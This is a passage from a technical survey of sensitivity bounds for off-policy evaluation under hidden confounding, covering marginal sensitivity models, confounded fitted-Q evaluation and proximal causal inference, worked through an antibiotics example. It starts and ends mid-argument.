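The gap between the older method's range and the sharp range can grow without limit when the records contain a variable that predicts the outcome. Dorn and Guo give an example in which a fair coin decides the recorded treatment, and the outcome equals a recorded variable X plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. At Λ = 2, the sharp range for the average treated outcome is −0.27 to 0.27, however much X varies. If X has a standard deviation of 3, the older method's range extends at least from −0.85 to 0.85. The older method allows for the possibility that patients with high X had a two-thirds chance of treatment, although half of them were recorded as treated.

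Dorn and Guo show that instead of enforcing the constraint separately for every value of X, it is enough to require that the weights reproduce the average of the cutoff quantile across patients. Their method, quantile balancing, estimates that quantile by regression and imposes this single condition. If the regression is wrong, the range in large samples is too wide rather than too narrow. But in a simulation with only 500 observations, one version's 90% confidence intervals contained the full sharp range just 85% of the time, approximately.

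They also applied quantile balancing to the wages of 668 young American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. The standard estimate was that union membership raised log wages by 0.23, but employers may have picked the more skilled workers for union jobs. At Λ = 2, the effect was still statistically significant with quantile balancing, while the older method's confidence interval included zero.

### Choosing a policy by its worst-case regret

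Policy evaluation is often used to decide whether to replace a current practice. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) compare each candidate policy with a baseline, such as the standard of care. Regret is the amount by which a candidate does worse than the baseline. Kallus and Zhou choose the candidate whose largest possible regret, across all allowed sets of weights, is smallest. The baseline's regret against itself is always zero, so the method departs from the baseline only for a policy that does better under every allowed set of weights.

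Suppose the baseline in the example is never to give antibiotics. Under the sharp bounds, always treating gains at least 0.67 − 0.565 = 0.105 at Λ = 2, so the hospital should switch. At Λ = 4, switching could lose 0.15, so the hospital should keep the baseline. The decision changes at Λ = 2.64. Kallus and Zhou divide by the total weight, as Zhao and colleagues do, so under their method the decision would change at Λ = 2.21.

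The worst-case regret of a fixed policy is quick to compute. The algorithm sorts the records by how much each adds to the regret, gives the maximum weight to those above a cutoff and the minimum to the rest, and searches for the cutoff that makes the regret largest. It then adjusts the policy slightly to reduce that worst case, and repeats. A variant also caps the total change in the weights, for settings where confounding affects only some exceptional patients. If the true weights lie within the limits and the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

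Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, where confounding had already misled doctors. An observational study in the Women's Health Initiative suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but the parallel randomised trial stopped that treatment early because heart disease had increased. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an invented bonus for treatment, which they varied to represent the therapy's other benefits. For moderate bonuses, standard methods produced policies that did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better at moderate values of Λ. When the bonus was so large that almost everyone benefited from treatment, the robust policy treated too few women and did worse than a standard one.

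### An efficient estimator of the sharp bound

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, by Konstantin Hess and colleagues, uses the sharp bounds to choose a policy. A formula for the bound replaces the search over weights, and the formula works for any finite number of treatments. The bound for a policy is the average, over patients, of the bounds for the actions the policy would choose.

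To use the formula, an analyst must estimate the blended action probability, the cutoff quantile, and the average results on either side of the cutoff. Errors in these estimates directly cause errors in the bound. Hess and colleagues remove most of this error with an influence function, which measures how much the bound would change if one kind of record became slightly more common. They average this function over the sample to estimate the leading error, then subtract that estimate.

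The example shows how this works. Let m be the lowest success rate that the 500 untreated patients could have had with antibiotics. At Λ = 4 it is 0.78/4 = 0.195, so the lower bound on V(1) is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.195 = 0.4875. Suppose a poor regression puts m at 0.3. Inserting that figure directly gives 0.54, which is too high to be a valid bound at this Λ. The correction adds, for each treated patient,

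[(1 − b)/b] × (Ỹ − m̂),

where m̂ is the fitted value and Ỹ is the patient's result after rescaling. The rescaling divides the distance from the cutoff by Λ for results above it and multiplies the distance by Λ for results below it. Here the cutoff is 0, so Ỹ is 0.25 for a success and 0 for a failure, with an average of 0.195. Over all 1,000 patients, the correction averages 0.5 × (0.195 − 0.3) = −0.0525, which restores 0.4875. As in doubly robust estimation, accurate action probabilities make up for a poor regression.

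Hess and colleagues prove that their estimator is efficient, meaning no comparable estimator has lower variance in large samples. The proof requires outcomes that vary continuously near the cutoff, so it does not cover success-or-failure outcomes like the one in the example. They also derive a finite-sample guarantee of improvement over a baseline.

In their main simulation, they varied the true strength of the confounding and gave both robust methods the correct Λ. The table shows the average improvement over a policy that chooses at random, so higher is better:

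| Method | Λ = 2 | Λ = 4 | Λ = 8 | Λ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard doubly robust | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Kallus and Zhou | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Hess and colleagues | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

With weak confounding, the standard method did best, and protecting against confounding reduced the improvement by about 14%. With stronger confounding, the new method did much better than the standard one, although its results at Λ = 16 varied widely between runs. In another test, the true Λ was 7 and the analyst's assumed value ranged from 1 to 100. Even at 100, where the bounds are close to Manski's, the new method beat the standard one.

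Part of this advantage comes from a difference in aims. Hess and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst-case value, while Kallus and Zhou choose the one with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. Hess and colleagues call the two objectives equivalent, but the example shows that they can lead to different choices. At Λ = 4, always treating has a higher worst-case value than never treating (0.4875 against 0.2625), yet its true value could still be 0.15 lower. A method that returns to the baseline as Λ grows will score poorly in a simulation where departing from the baseline improves outcomes, but a hospital worried about doing harm may still prefer it.

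Hess and colleagues also used the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Their method found the best policy for prolonging survival, and it performed best at Λ = 24. But if the four groups were equally large, the deletions made the odds of receiving aspirin differ by a factor of only about 3 between the two blood-pressure groups. So the value of Λ that works best in a test doesn't estimate how strong the confounding is.

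### Doses instead of a choice between treatments

When a decision sets a dose, as many do, a single limit on the odds is hard to defend, because a hidden variable may barely affect the choice between 10 and 11 milligrams but strongly affect the choice between 10 and 100. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen instead use a function that sets a separate limit for each pair of doses. Under the marginal model, the bound keeps its form. For patients who received dose t′, the lowest possible average under dose t comes from the results of patients who did receive t, with the cutoff at the 1/(Λ + 1) quantile for that pair. Estimates converge more slowly than for a yes-or-no treatment, because hardly anyone receives exactly that dose. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) uses a similar model to study the effect of a small change in everyone's dose.

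Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, uses two assumptions instead of odds. The first is that a patient group's average outcome changes only gradually with dose, and the second is that groups who received similar doses would respond similarly to the same dose. The observed average at any dose then limits what the unobserved averages at nearby doses can be, and the sharp bound uses whichever observed dose gives the tightest limit. The method also works for doses that nobody received, where the odds-based models give no result.

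Zhang compared the width of his bounds with that of bounds from a continuous marginal model, measuring both as a share of the outcome's range. In simulations, the marginal model's bounds were narrower, at about 0.05 against 0.11. In a model built from the stroke trial, Zhang's were narrower, at 0.037 against 0.076. The comparison gave the marginal model an advantage, because Zhang set its parameter using the true effects, which no analyst would know. His own bounds also depend on constants that the analyst must choose, but data can refute these if the observed average outcome changes faster between doses than the constants allow.

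### The break-even value

The antibiotics data are compatible with every Λ of 1 or more, so they cannot rule out any of these values, and a critic can call any choice arbitrary. Analysts usually respond by reporting the value at which their conclusion would fail and leaving readers to judge whether hidden influence could be that strong. The idea goes back to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. As Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen recount, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated in 1959 that a hidden cause would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association, which they considered implausible.

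In the example, we can no longer conclude that antibiotics help once Λ reaches 2.64. This would happen if antibiotics did nothing and clinicians could foresee who would recover, making the outcome itself the hidden variable. Of the 400 patients who did not recover, 110 received antibiotics and 290 did not, so their odds of treatment were 0.38, or 1/2.64 of the blended odds. Of the 600 who recovered, 390 received antibiotics, so their odds were 1.86. The two odds differ by a factor of 4.90, which is the break-even value on Rosenbaum's scale.

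Real confounders predict outcomes less well than that. The variable U in the example raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.9, and Λ had to be 4 for it to produce the same records with no treatment effect. A break-even value is conservative because a less predictive confounder must influence treatment more strongly to overturn the finding. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) relaxes the worst case by an adjustable amount, and even a small relaxation can raise the break-even value considerably.

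Sampling error lowers the break-even value. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) uses the term "sensitivity value" for the point at which a statistical conclusion changes. With 1,000 patients in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the smallest possible benefit starts to include zero when Λ reaches about 2.2. With 100,000 patients, that threshold rises to about 2.6. As the number of patients grows, the threshold approaches 2.64, a limit Rosenbaum called the design sensitivity.

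A study can have a higher limit if the effect is larger or the outcome less noisy. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) found in simulations that these two factors matter most under the marginal model. For normally distributed outcomes, Dorn and Guo's exact formula gives a break-even value of 2 for an apparent effect of 0.55 standard deviations of the unexplained variation, and 4 for an effect of 1.05. Recording better predictors of the outcome therefore helps, even if they did not influence treatment. An instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment, can also help. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen obtained narrower confidence sets by adding one in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026).

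Judging whether a confounder as strong as the break-even value exists requires outside evidence or a comparison with recorded variables. The comparison can mislead because Λ limits the hidden influence on every patient, not on the typical one. If 1% of patients had an unrecorded allergy that ruled out antibiotics, their odds of treatment would be zero and no finite Λ would be valid, although so few patients could change V(1) by at most 0.01. Some newer models limit the average hidden influence instead. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that these models give narrower bounds, but consider their parameters harder to interpret.

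## How are bounds on the value computed over many decisions?

Suppose patients in the antibiotics example need several courses of treatment. Before each course, a new complication arises with probability 0.5, and clinicians respond to it as before. The reward is 1 if every course succeeds, and the first failure ends the episode with a reward of 0. Always treating has a true value of 0.6² = 0.36 over two courses and 0.6⁵ = 0.08 over five. Ordinary FQE returns 0.78² = 0.61 and 0.78⁵ = 0.29, so its estimate is 1.7 times the true value after two courses and 3.7 times after five.

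For a given limit Γ or Λ, the width of the range for the whole sequence also depends on whether the hidden variable acts at one decision or at all of them, and on whether its value depends on earlier steps.

### Confounding at one known step

In the sepsis case, Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affect only the first decision, whether to start antibiotics. This confounded step is written t*. For patients who received action a at t*, the records contain what happened next. For the other patients, the analyst needs to know what would have happened if they had received a.

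The two groups may differ in their potential outcomes. Let the likelihood ratio L(w) be the share of the second group with potential outcomes w, divided by the share of the first group with the same w. By Bayes' rule, L(w) is proportional to the odds against receiving a among patients with outcomes w. Rosenbaum's limit therefore implies that L(w) is at most Γ times L(w′) for any other list of outcomes w′. L must also average 1 over the first group, because the shares in the second group add up to 1.

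The lowest possible value comes from giving bad results high ratios and good results low ones. For a single course, the true figure in the example is Γ = 16. If successes have the ratio ℓ and failures have 16ℓ, then 0.78ℓ + 0.22 × 16ℓ = 1, so ℓ = 0.233. At least 0.78 × 0.233 = 0.18 of the untreated patients would then have recovered with antibiotics. The lower bound on the value of always treating is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.48.

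Solving this problem separately for every recorded history is impossible when the records contain continuous measurements. Namkoong and colleagues turn it into a regression with an asymmetric squared loss. If z is the result minus the prediction, the loss is

½z² when z is positive, and ½Γz² when z is negative.

With Γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. With Γ = 16, a prediction that is too high is penalised 16 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the fitted values fall. In the example, the best prediction f minimises 0.78(1 − f)² + 16 × 0.22f², which gives f = 0.78 / 4.3 = 0.18, the same rate as before.

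Importance weights handle the other decisions. The regression's target is the total reward R multiplied by the ratios ρ for all steps after t*, which adjusts for the difference between the clinicians' later choices and those of π. Let h be the history at t*, and let κ(h, a) be the fitted value for action a. The lower bound on V(π) is

E[b(a | h) × W × R] + E[ρ₁ × … × ρ_{t*−1} × Σₐ π(a | h)(1 − b(a | h)) κ(h, a)].

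The first term covers patients who received the action in question, and the second covers those who did not. The method needs one regression for each action available at t*. A direct extension of the single-decision method would need one for every possible sequence of actions from t* onwards. With eight actions and five steps, that is 32,768 regressions instead of eight.

With unlimited data, the result is always a valid lower bound, though it may be somewhat below the exact worst case. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the estimated κ converges to the right function if a linear model can represent that function and the estimates of the behaviour policy are consistent.

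They compare this bound with a naive one, which divides every positive weighted reward by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. In the example, the naive lower bound is 0.78 / 16 = 0.05, far below the lower bound of 0.39 that holds with no limit on confounding. It is so low because it also discounts the treated patients' own results, which are in the records.

In the sepsis simulation, an episode lasts up to five steps and ends with a reward of 1 for discharge or −1 for death. Namkoong and colleagues let the first antibiotics decision depend on the random draws that govern a patient's progress, so patients who were going to do well were more likely to receive the drug. They compared two policies that differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the start. Giving them is truly better, but the standard estimates exaggerated the benefit even with a true Γ of 2, and the naive bounds at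 that level were too wide to show which policy was better. When the true Γ was 5, the new bounds favoured antibiotics for every assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the naive bounds did so only up to 1.75. An analyst who assumed the true value of 5 would therefore have identified the better policy only with the new bounds.

A second simulation, based on a trial with minimally verbal autistic children, has confounding at the second of two decisions. Children start with therapist-led language sessions. After 12 weeks, clinicians may add a speech-generating device for those progressing slowly, and they may sense which children would benefit. In one version, this adaptive policy was worse than using the device throughout, but the standard estimate ranked it higher. The bounds at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better,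 and that conclusion held up to Γ = 4.2.

Both simulations were built so that only one step is confounded, as the method assumes. The method also has the variance of importance sampling, and Namkoong and colleagues found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps. Allowing even two to five confounded decisions would mean multiplying several unknown likelihood ratios together. The resulting optimisation problem is no longer convex, so it may have many local solutions, and their method does not cover it.

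### A process that never ends

Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step, but they require the process and both policies to stay the same over time. They evaluate the long-run average reward, which depends only on how much time the process spends in each state. Let p_b(s) and p_π(s) be the long-run shares of time in state s under the behaviour and evaluation policies, and let w(s) = p_π(s) / p_b(s). If Φ(s) is the reward for being in state s, the value is

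Σₛ p_b(s) w(s) Φ(s).

This density ratio replaces the product of H action ratios, so no term in the formula grows with the horizon. The assumption about the hidden variable ensures that w depends only on the recorded state.

The ratio has to satisfy a balance equation, because in the long run the process enters each state as often as it leaves it. For every state k,

w(k) = Σ P_b(j, a | next state is k) × w(j) × π(a | j) × g(j, a, k),

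where the sum runs over all previous states j and actions a. The records supply the first factor, and the analyst knows π. The factor g(j, a, k) is the average of 1 / b(a | j, u) over the recorded moves from j to k under action a. It depends on the hidden variable, so the equation is only partly known.

The sensitivity model puts the same limits on g as on the weights for a single decision. With b short for b(a | j), g must lie between

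1/(Λb) + 1 − 1/Λ and Λ/b + 1 − Λ.

Kallus and Zhou print the two expressions swapped, so with b = 0.5 and Λ = 4, their lower limit would be 5, above their upper limit of 1.25.

The weights must also account for every visit to a state, so for each state j and action a, the sum over k of P_b(a, k | j) × g(j, a, k) must equal 1. Kallus and Zhou state a constraint that pools the current states and uses the probability of the next state given the action. Under confounding, this constraint appears to hold only if that probability is for an imposed action, and such a probability cannot be obtained from the records.

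A long-run version of the antibiotics example shows how the equation works. Each day, a patient is in a good or bad state, and the previous day's decision determines the chances as in the original table, whatever state the patient was in. In the records, 60% of days are good, and treatment preceded 65% of those good days. If always treating gave only 0.4875 good days per day, w(good) would be 0.4875 / 0.6 = 0.8125. The balance equation would then require 0.65 × g = 0.8125, so g = 1.25, which is the lower limit at Λ = 4. A value of 0.45 is ruled out because it would require g to be about 1.15, which is below that limit.

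A linear program, which computers solve reliably, can check whether some allowed g satisfies the balance equation for a proposed w. It finds the g that minimises the total imbalance, and w is possible if that minimum is zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that the values of all possible w form a sharp range, and that the estimated range converges to it as data accumulate.

Finding the ends of the range is much harder, because w and g are both unknown and the equation multiplies them. The problem can be rewritten exactly as one large linear program, but the program's size grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Kallus and Zhou recommend a general-purpose solver for small problems and use gradient descent for larger ones. Gradient descent improves g in small steps, correcting it after each one to restore the balance, but it can stop at a local solution. If it does, the reported lower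 bound is higher than the true one, and the range is too narrow to be safe.

They tested the bounds on small problems. In a random walk between two states, the policy that generated the data chose an action with probability 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the hidden variable, which corresponds to Λ = 3. At this Λ, the bounds contained the true value of 1.5 for every version of the walk they tried. In a 3 × 3 grid with a hidden wind, the estimated bounds stabilized as the records grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, although larger values of Λ tended to increase the error in small samples.

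### A worst case at every step

When episodes have a fixed length and the confounder is memoryless, an analyst can work backwards, as in ordinary FQE, and take the worst case at each step. Bruns-Smith introduced this method, confounded FQE, in 2021, and Kausik and colleagues extended it to hidden variables that depend on the current state. Under the marginal model, the weight that would correct the regression, b(a | s) / b(a | s, u), lies between

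α = b + (1 − b)/Λ and β = b + Λ(1 − b),

where b is short for b(a | s). The algorithm for a lower bound is as follows:

1. Estimate b(a | s) and the frequencies of the next states from the records, and compute α and β for each state and action.
2. Set the value after the last step to zero.
3. For each state and action at the current step, add the reward to the value already computed for each possible next state. Choose weights between α and β that average 1 and make the weighted average of these sums as small as possible.
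4. Average the results over the actions that π would choose, which gives the lower bound for each state. Move back one step and repeat from step 3.

For an upper bound, the analyst maximises instead. In the example with Λ = 4, the weights are between 0.625 and 2.5, and the lowest success rate for one treated course is 0.4875, as before. With several courses, the recursion multiplies this figure by itself:

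| Assumed limit | Always treating, two courses | Always treating, five courses |
|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 (ordinary FQE) | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Λ = 2 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| Λ = 4 (the true figure) | 0.24 to 0.74 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.01 to 0.56 |
| True value | 0.36 | 0.08 |

At Λ = 4, the highest possible value is about three times the lowest after two courses and about 17 times the lowest after five. The error from setting the limit too low also grows with the number of courses. At Λ = 2, the lower bound exceeds the true value by a quarter after two courses and by nearly three quarters after five.

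Kausik and colleagues bound the errors when Λ = 1 + ε and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the error of ordinary FQE is of order εH² for small ε (Theorem 2), and the lower bound from confounded FQE falls short of the true value by at most 2εH² (Theorem 3). The horizon H is squared because a wrong weight at one step can shift the expected reward from all the remaining steps. Each shift is proportional to ε times the number of steps left, so the shifts add up to a total proportional to εH². They had also shown that an error of at least εH is sometimes unavoidable, which is smaller than εH² by a factor of H.

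The bounds can be much tighter than the guarantees suggest. In the two-worlds example, with 50 decisions and Λ = 1.087, Theorem 3 allows a shortfall of about 435, although the largest possible reward is 50. Confounded FQE, however, returns a range of exactly 24 to 26, the true values in the two worlds. A worst-case margin subtracted from the ordinary estimate of 25 would have to exceed 100.

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) examines how the gap between the ordinary and robust values grows in a simple case. The state is one number that follows a linear rule with normally distributed noise, and the reward is proportional to it. The paper's upper bound on the gap grows only logarithmically with Λ. It grows in proportion to the horizon H if disturbances die out, in proportion to H² if they persist undiminished, and exponentially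 with H if they amplify. The exponential growth does not contradict the εH² result, because rewards in this case have no upper limit.

### When separate worst cases are too cautious

The recursion chooses the worst case for each step independently of the others. The resulting bounds are exact if the confounder is memoryless, the process can differ from step to step, and there are only two actions. With more actions, the recursion does not enforce the requirement that the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 for each hidden value. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that the bounds remain valid in this case but may be wider than necessary. This problem does not arise for a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, because only that action's worst case enters the calculation.

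If the process stays the same over time, worst cases chosen separately for each decision can contradict each other. Suppose the reward in the antibiotics example were one point if the first course succeeds and one point if the second fails, with both courses always given. If treatment has the same success rate p both times, the expected reward is p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever p is. The recursion uses the lowest possible success rate for the first course and the highest for the second, so at Λ = 4 its lower bound is 0.4875 + (1 − 0.8625) = 0.625. Its upper bound is 1.375. No single success rate could produce either figure. In the original example, a single rate can produce the lower bound, because a low success rate is the worst case at every course.

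The model-based method of Kausik and colleagues removes this source of width by using the same set of transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), at every step. Each probability must lie between α and β times the corresponding frequency in the records, and the probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. Among all sets that satisfy these limits, the method searches for the one that gives π the lowest value. If the clinicians' habits changed over time, the limits from every period apply at once, which can narrow the range further.

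The resulting lower bound is never looser than that of confounded FQE, and its error is also of order εH² (Theorem 4). If the transition probabilities may vary from step to step, the two methods give the same bound. As the amount of data grows, the estimated bound converges to the one that unlimited data would give, but Theorem 5 does not provide a rate. With few records, the estimated lower bound can lie above the true value, so Kausik and colleagues offer a version that widens the limits to allow for sampling error and is valid with a chosen probability.

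Using the same probabilities at every step makes the optimisation nonconvex, as in the infinite-horizon method. A faster version uses gradient descent, but its lower bound can again be too high if the search is incomplete. Confounded FQE avoids this risk because each of its small problems is a linear program.

Kausik and colleagues compared the methods on a 4 × 4 grid with eight decisions and values of Λ from 1 to 50. The model-based bound was at least as tight as that of confounded FQE from all 16 starting positions, but markedly tighter from only some of them. The margin-based bound from ordinary FQE was useless because the ordinary estimate was at most −0.7, and subtracting the margin put the bound below −32 at Λ = 2. Kausik and colleagues also used the model-based bound to improve a policy, alternately finding the worst transition probabilities and adjusting the policy to do better under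 them. The lower bound for the new policy eventually exceeded the true values of both the behaviour policy and the initial policy.

### Continuous states and conditional quantiles

Confounded FQE solves a separate problem for every state and action, which is impossible when states are lists of continuous measurements. Bruns-Smith and Zhou replace these problems with regressions. Let Y be the reward plus the robust value of the next state. The worst-case average of Y for a given state and action is

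α × (average of Y) + (1 − α) × (average of the lowest 1/(Λ + 1) share of Y).

In the one-course example with Λ = 4, α is 0.625 and the lowest fifth of results are all failures, so the bound is 0.625 × 0.78 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.4875. The formula requires the cutoff for the lowest share of results. This cutoff varies with the state and action, so it is a conditional quantile.

The robust fitted-Q method first estimates the behaviour policy and computes α. Then, from the last step to the first, it does the following:

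1. Compute Y for each record, using the robust values from the step after it.
2. Estimate the cutoff Z for each state and action by quantile regression.
3. Use Z to turn each Y into an adjusted outcome whose average is the worst-case average.
4. Regress the adjusted outcomes on state and action to get the robust Q function.
5. To evaluate a policy, average this function over the actions that the policy would choose. To learn a policy, take the action with the highest robust value instead.

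Bruns-Smith and Zhou reduce the effect of errors in Z by orthogonalisation, which cancels the leading part of the error, much as the correction of Hess and colleagues does for a single decision. If q = 1/(Λ + 1), the part of the adjusted outcome that represents the lowest share is

[Y × 1(Y ≤ Z) − Z × (1(Y ≤ Z) − q)] / q,

where 1(Y ≤ Z) equals 1 if Y is at or below the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The second term averages zero when Z is correct.

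Suppose Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Λ = 4. The correct cutoff is 0.2, and the lowest fifth of results average 0.1. If the regression returns a cutoff of 0.25, the uncorrected formula gives 0.156 and the corrected one gives 0.094. The correction reduces the error from 0.056 to 0.006, and halving the error in the cutoff would reduce the remaining error to a quarter. A wrong cutoff can only lower the corrected average, so in large samples it makes a lower bound more cautious. The correction does not protect against errors in the estimated behaviour policy, which enter through α. That protection would require inverse probabilities, which Bruns-Smith and Zhou left out because they can make estimates unstable.

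They tested the correction in a simulation with 25 state variables, four decisions and a data set of size 5,000. The linear models could not represent the true quantiles exactly, as one would expect in practice. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated robust value:

| Λ | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 5.25 | 11 | 0.56 |
| 8.5 | 51 | 0.71 |
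| 15 | 433 | 2.7 |

At Λ = 15, the uncorrected method chose the wrong action 8.2% of the time and the corrected one 0.004%. Errors grow with Λ under both methods because the bound then depends on a smaller and more extreme share of the results. These figures measure how accurately each method computes the worst case, not how close the worst case is to the true value.

Another simulation measured the true value of the learned policies. A patient's health varied over five decisions, and a hidden condition that usually lasted from one step to the next changed the effects of two of the three treatments. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration, the policy-learning version of FQE, always chose the aggressive treatment, and its policies were worth −2.34 on average. The robust method's policies were worth −1.86 at Λ = 3, and −1.64 when the state also included the previous step. The robust method therefore reduced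 the harm from confounding, but it did not find the simple policy of always choosing the moderate treatment, which is worth 0, even though its assumed Λ exceeded the true Λ of about 2.

### Checking whether the confounder has memory

All these recursions require the confounder to be memoryless. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to two properties that can be checked in the records. The first is that, given the current recorded state, earlier states and actions do not help predict the clinicians' next action. The second is that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions do not help predict the next state. The main condition for this equivalence is faithfulness, which rules out behaviour policies under which separate dependencies cancel out.

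In the antibiotics example, suppose a patient's complication lasted through both courses instead of arising anew in each. Among patients who succeeded in the first course, clinicians would then treat in the second course 75% of those they had treated in the first, but only 46% of those they had not. Both groups have the same recorded state, so the difference would show that the state omits something that persists. The hidden coin example would fail the same test, because each action helps predict the next.

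Bruns-Smith and Zhou propose testing whether one more step of history in the records improves predictions of the next state. If it does, the analyst can add that step to the state and test again. This handles short-lived hidden variables, such as a side effect of the last treatment. But each added step makes matching histories rarer, so the effective amount of data can fall exponentially with the number of steps added. For lasting traits that the records barely reflect, such as socio-economic status, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their method and recommend collecting better measurements or using methods for partially observable processes.

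Passing the test does not limit Λ, because a memoryless confounder can strongly influence every decision and leave no trace in the history. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest choosing Λ by removing each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. For example, an analyst who believes no hidden variable matters more than smoking status could use the figure for smoking as Λ.

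### Bounds without a sensitivity parameter

An analyst who cannot defend any limit on Λ can still run a backward recursion, provided that rewards have a known minimum and maximum. It applies Manski's argument at every step. For a lower bound, the value of action a in state s is

b(a | s) × (recorded average of reward plus next value) + (1 − b(a | s)) × (lowest reward plus lowest next value).

In the example, this gives the "no limit" row of the table, where the value of always treating for five courses could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.56.

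The usefulness of such a range depends mainly on how often the behaviour policy agrees with the evaluation policy. Each step multiplies the weight on recorded results by b(a | s). After ten decisions, that weight is 0.001 if the clinicians agree with π half the time, and the bound is close to the worst possible value. If they agree 95% of the time, the weight is 0.60. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim derived bounds with few restrictions on the confounder in 2019 and used them to guide learning from new experiments. Namkoong and colleagues consider those bounds quite conservative for off-policy evaluation alone.

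Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) estimate such bounds without a model of the process, using causal eligibility traces. An eligibility trace is a running record of recently visited states and actions, which the algorithm uses to update the values of the decisions that led to each new reward. The method also covers actions missing from the data, for which b(a | s) is zero and the bound consists entirely of the worst case.

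Wide bounds can still help to choose a policy, because the choice depends on how the actions' lower bounds compare with each other, not on how close they are to the true values. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the lower bound to train a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from images. The method outperformed a standard deep Q-network on twelve Atari games with hidden confounders. The higher game scores show that it learned better policies, but not that the bounds are narrow enough to certify a policy before anyone uses it.

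## When can noisy measurements stand in for the hidden variable?

The bounds so far assume a limit on how strongly the hidden variable acts. Many records also contain noisy measurements of that variable, called proxies, such as a remark in a nurse's notes or a later test result. Treating a proxy as if it were the hidden variable removes only part of the bias, but two proxies of the right kinds can remove all of it, with no limit on Γ or Λ. In 2018, Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen proved this for a single decision. Statisticians call the approach proximal causal inference.

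### The conditions on the two proxies

In the antibiotics example, suppose the ambulance crew notes whether the patient seems free of the complication (Z), and a laboratory test for it (W) comes back after the clinicians have decided. Each variable equals 1 if it indicates no complication. The crew's note is the action-side proxy, so clinicians may act on it, but it must not affect recovery. The test is the outcome-side proxy, so it may be related to recovery for reasons other than U, but it must not influence the decision, and the decision must not change its result.

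Three independence conditions express this. Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under action a, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

1. Among patients with the same U, the action is unrelated to how they would respond: A ⊥ Y(a) | U.
2. Among patients with the same U and the same action, the action-side proxy is unrelated to how they would respond: Z ⊥ Y(a) | U, A.
3. Among patients with the same U, the outcome-side proxy is unrelated to the action and to the other proxy: W ⊥ (Z, A) | U.

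*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) uses a single, slightly stronger condition, which for one decision amounts to (Z, A) ⊥ (W, Y(a)) | U.

The method also needs bridge functions. A bridge function is a function of a proxy whose average, given the hidden variable, equals the quantity an analyst would compute if that variable were visible. The outcome bridge h replaces the regression, and the action bridge q replaces the inverse probability of the action:

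E[h(W, a) | U] = E[Y | U, A = a],

E[q(Z, a) | U, A = a] = 1 / b(a | U).

Bridge existence is the assumption that such functions exist. An analyst cannot solve these equations directly because they contain U, but can solve two observable versions:

E[h(W, a) | Z, A = a] = E[Y | Z, A = a],

E[q(Z, a) | W, A = a] = 1 / b(a | W).

A further condition, completeness, ensures that a solution to the first observable equation is a true outcome bridge. Let g(U) be the error of a candidate h at hidden value U, that is, E[Y | U, A = a] − E[h(W, a) | U]. If h solves the observable equation, g averages zero among the treated patients at every value of Z. Completeness means that Z reflects the hidden variable in enough detail to rule out any error that cancels in this way:

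if E[g(U) | Z, A = a] = 0 for every value of Z, then g(U) = 0 for every U.

The value of always taking action a is then the average of h(W, a) over all patients, treated and untreated.

*A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) shows that completeness is not always necessary. If a true action bridge exists, any solution to the observable outcome equation gives the right policy value, even if that solution is not a true outcome bridge. Likewise, if a true outcome bridge exists, any solution to the observable action equation gives the right value.

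### Two binary proxies in the antibiotics example

Let each proxy match U with probability 0.9, with independent errors, and suppose neither influences the clinicians. The expected counts among the 500 treated patients are as follows:

| Crew's note | Test W = 1 | Test W = 0 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 325 | 45 | 327 |
| Z = 0 | 45 | 85 | 63 |

The observable outcome equation gives one condition for each row:

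325 h(1) + 45 h(0) = 327,

45 h(1) + 85 h(0) = 63.

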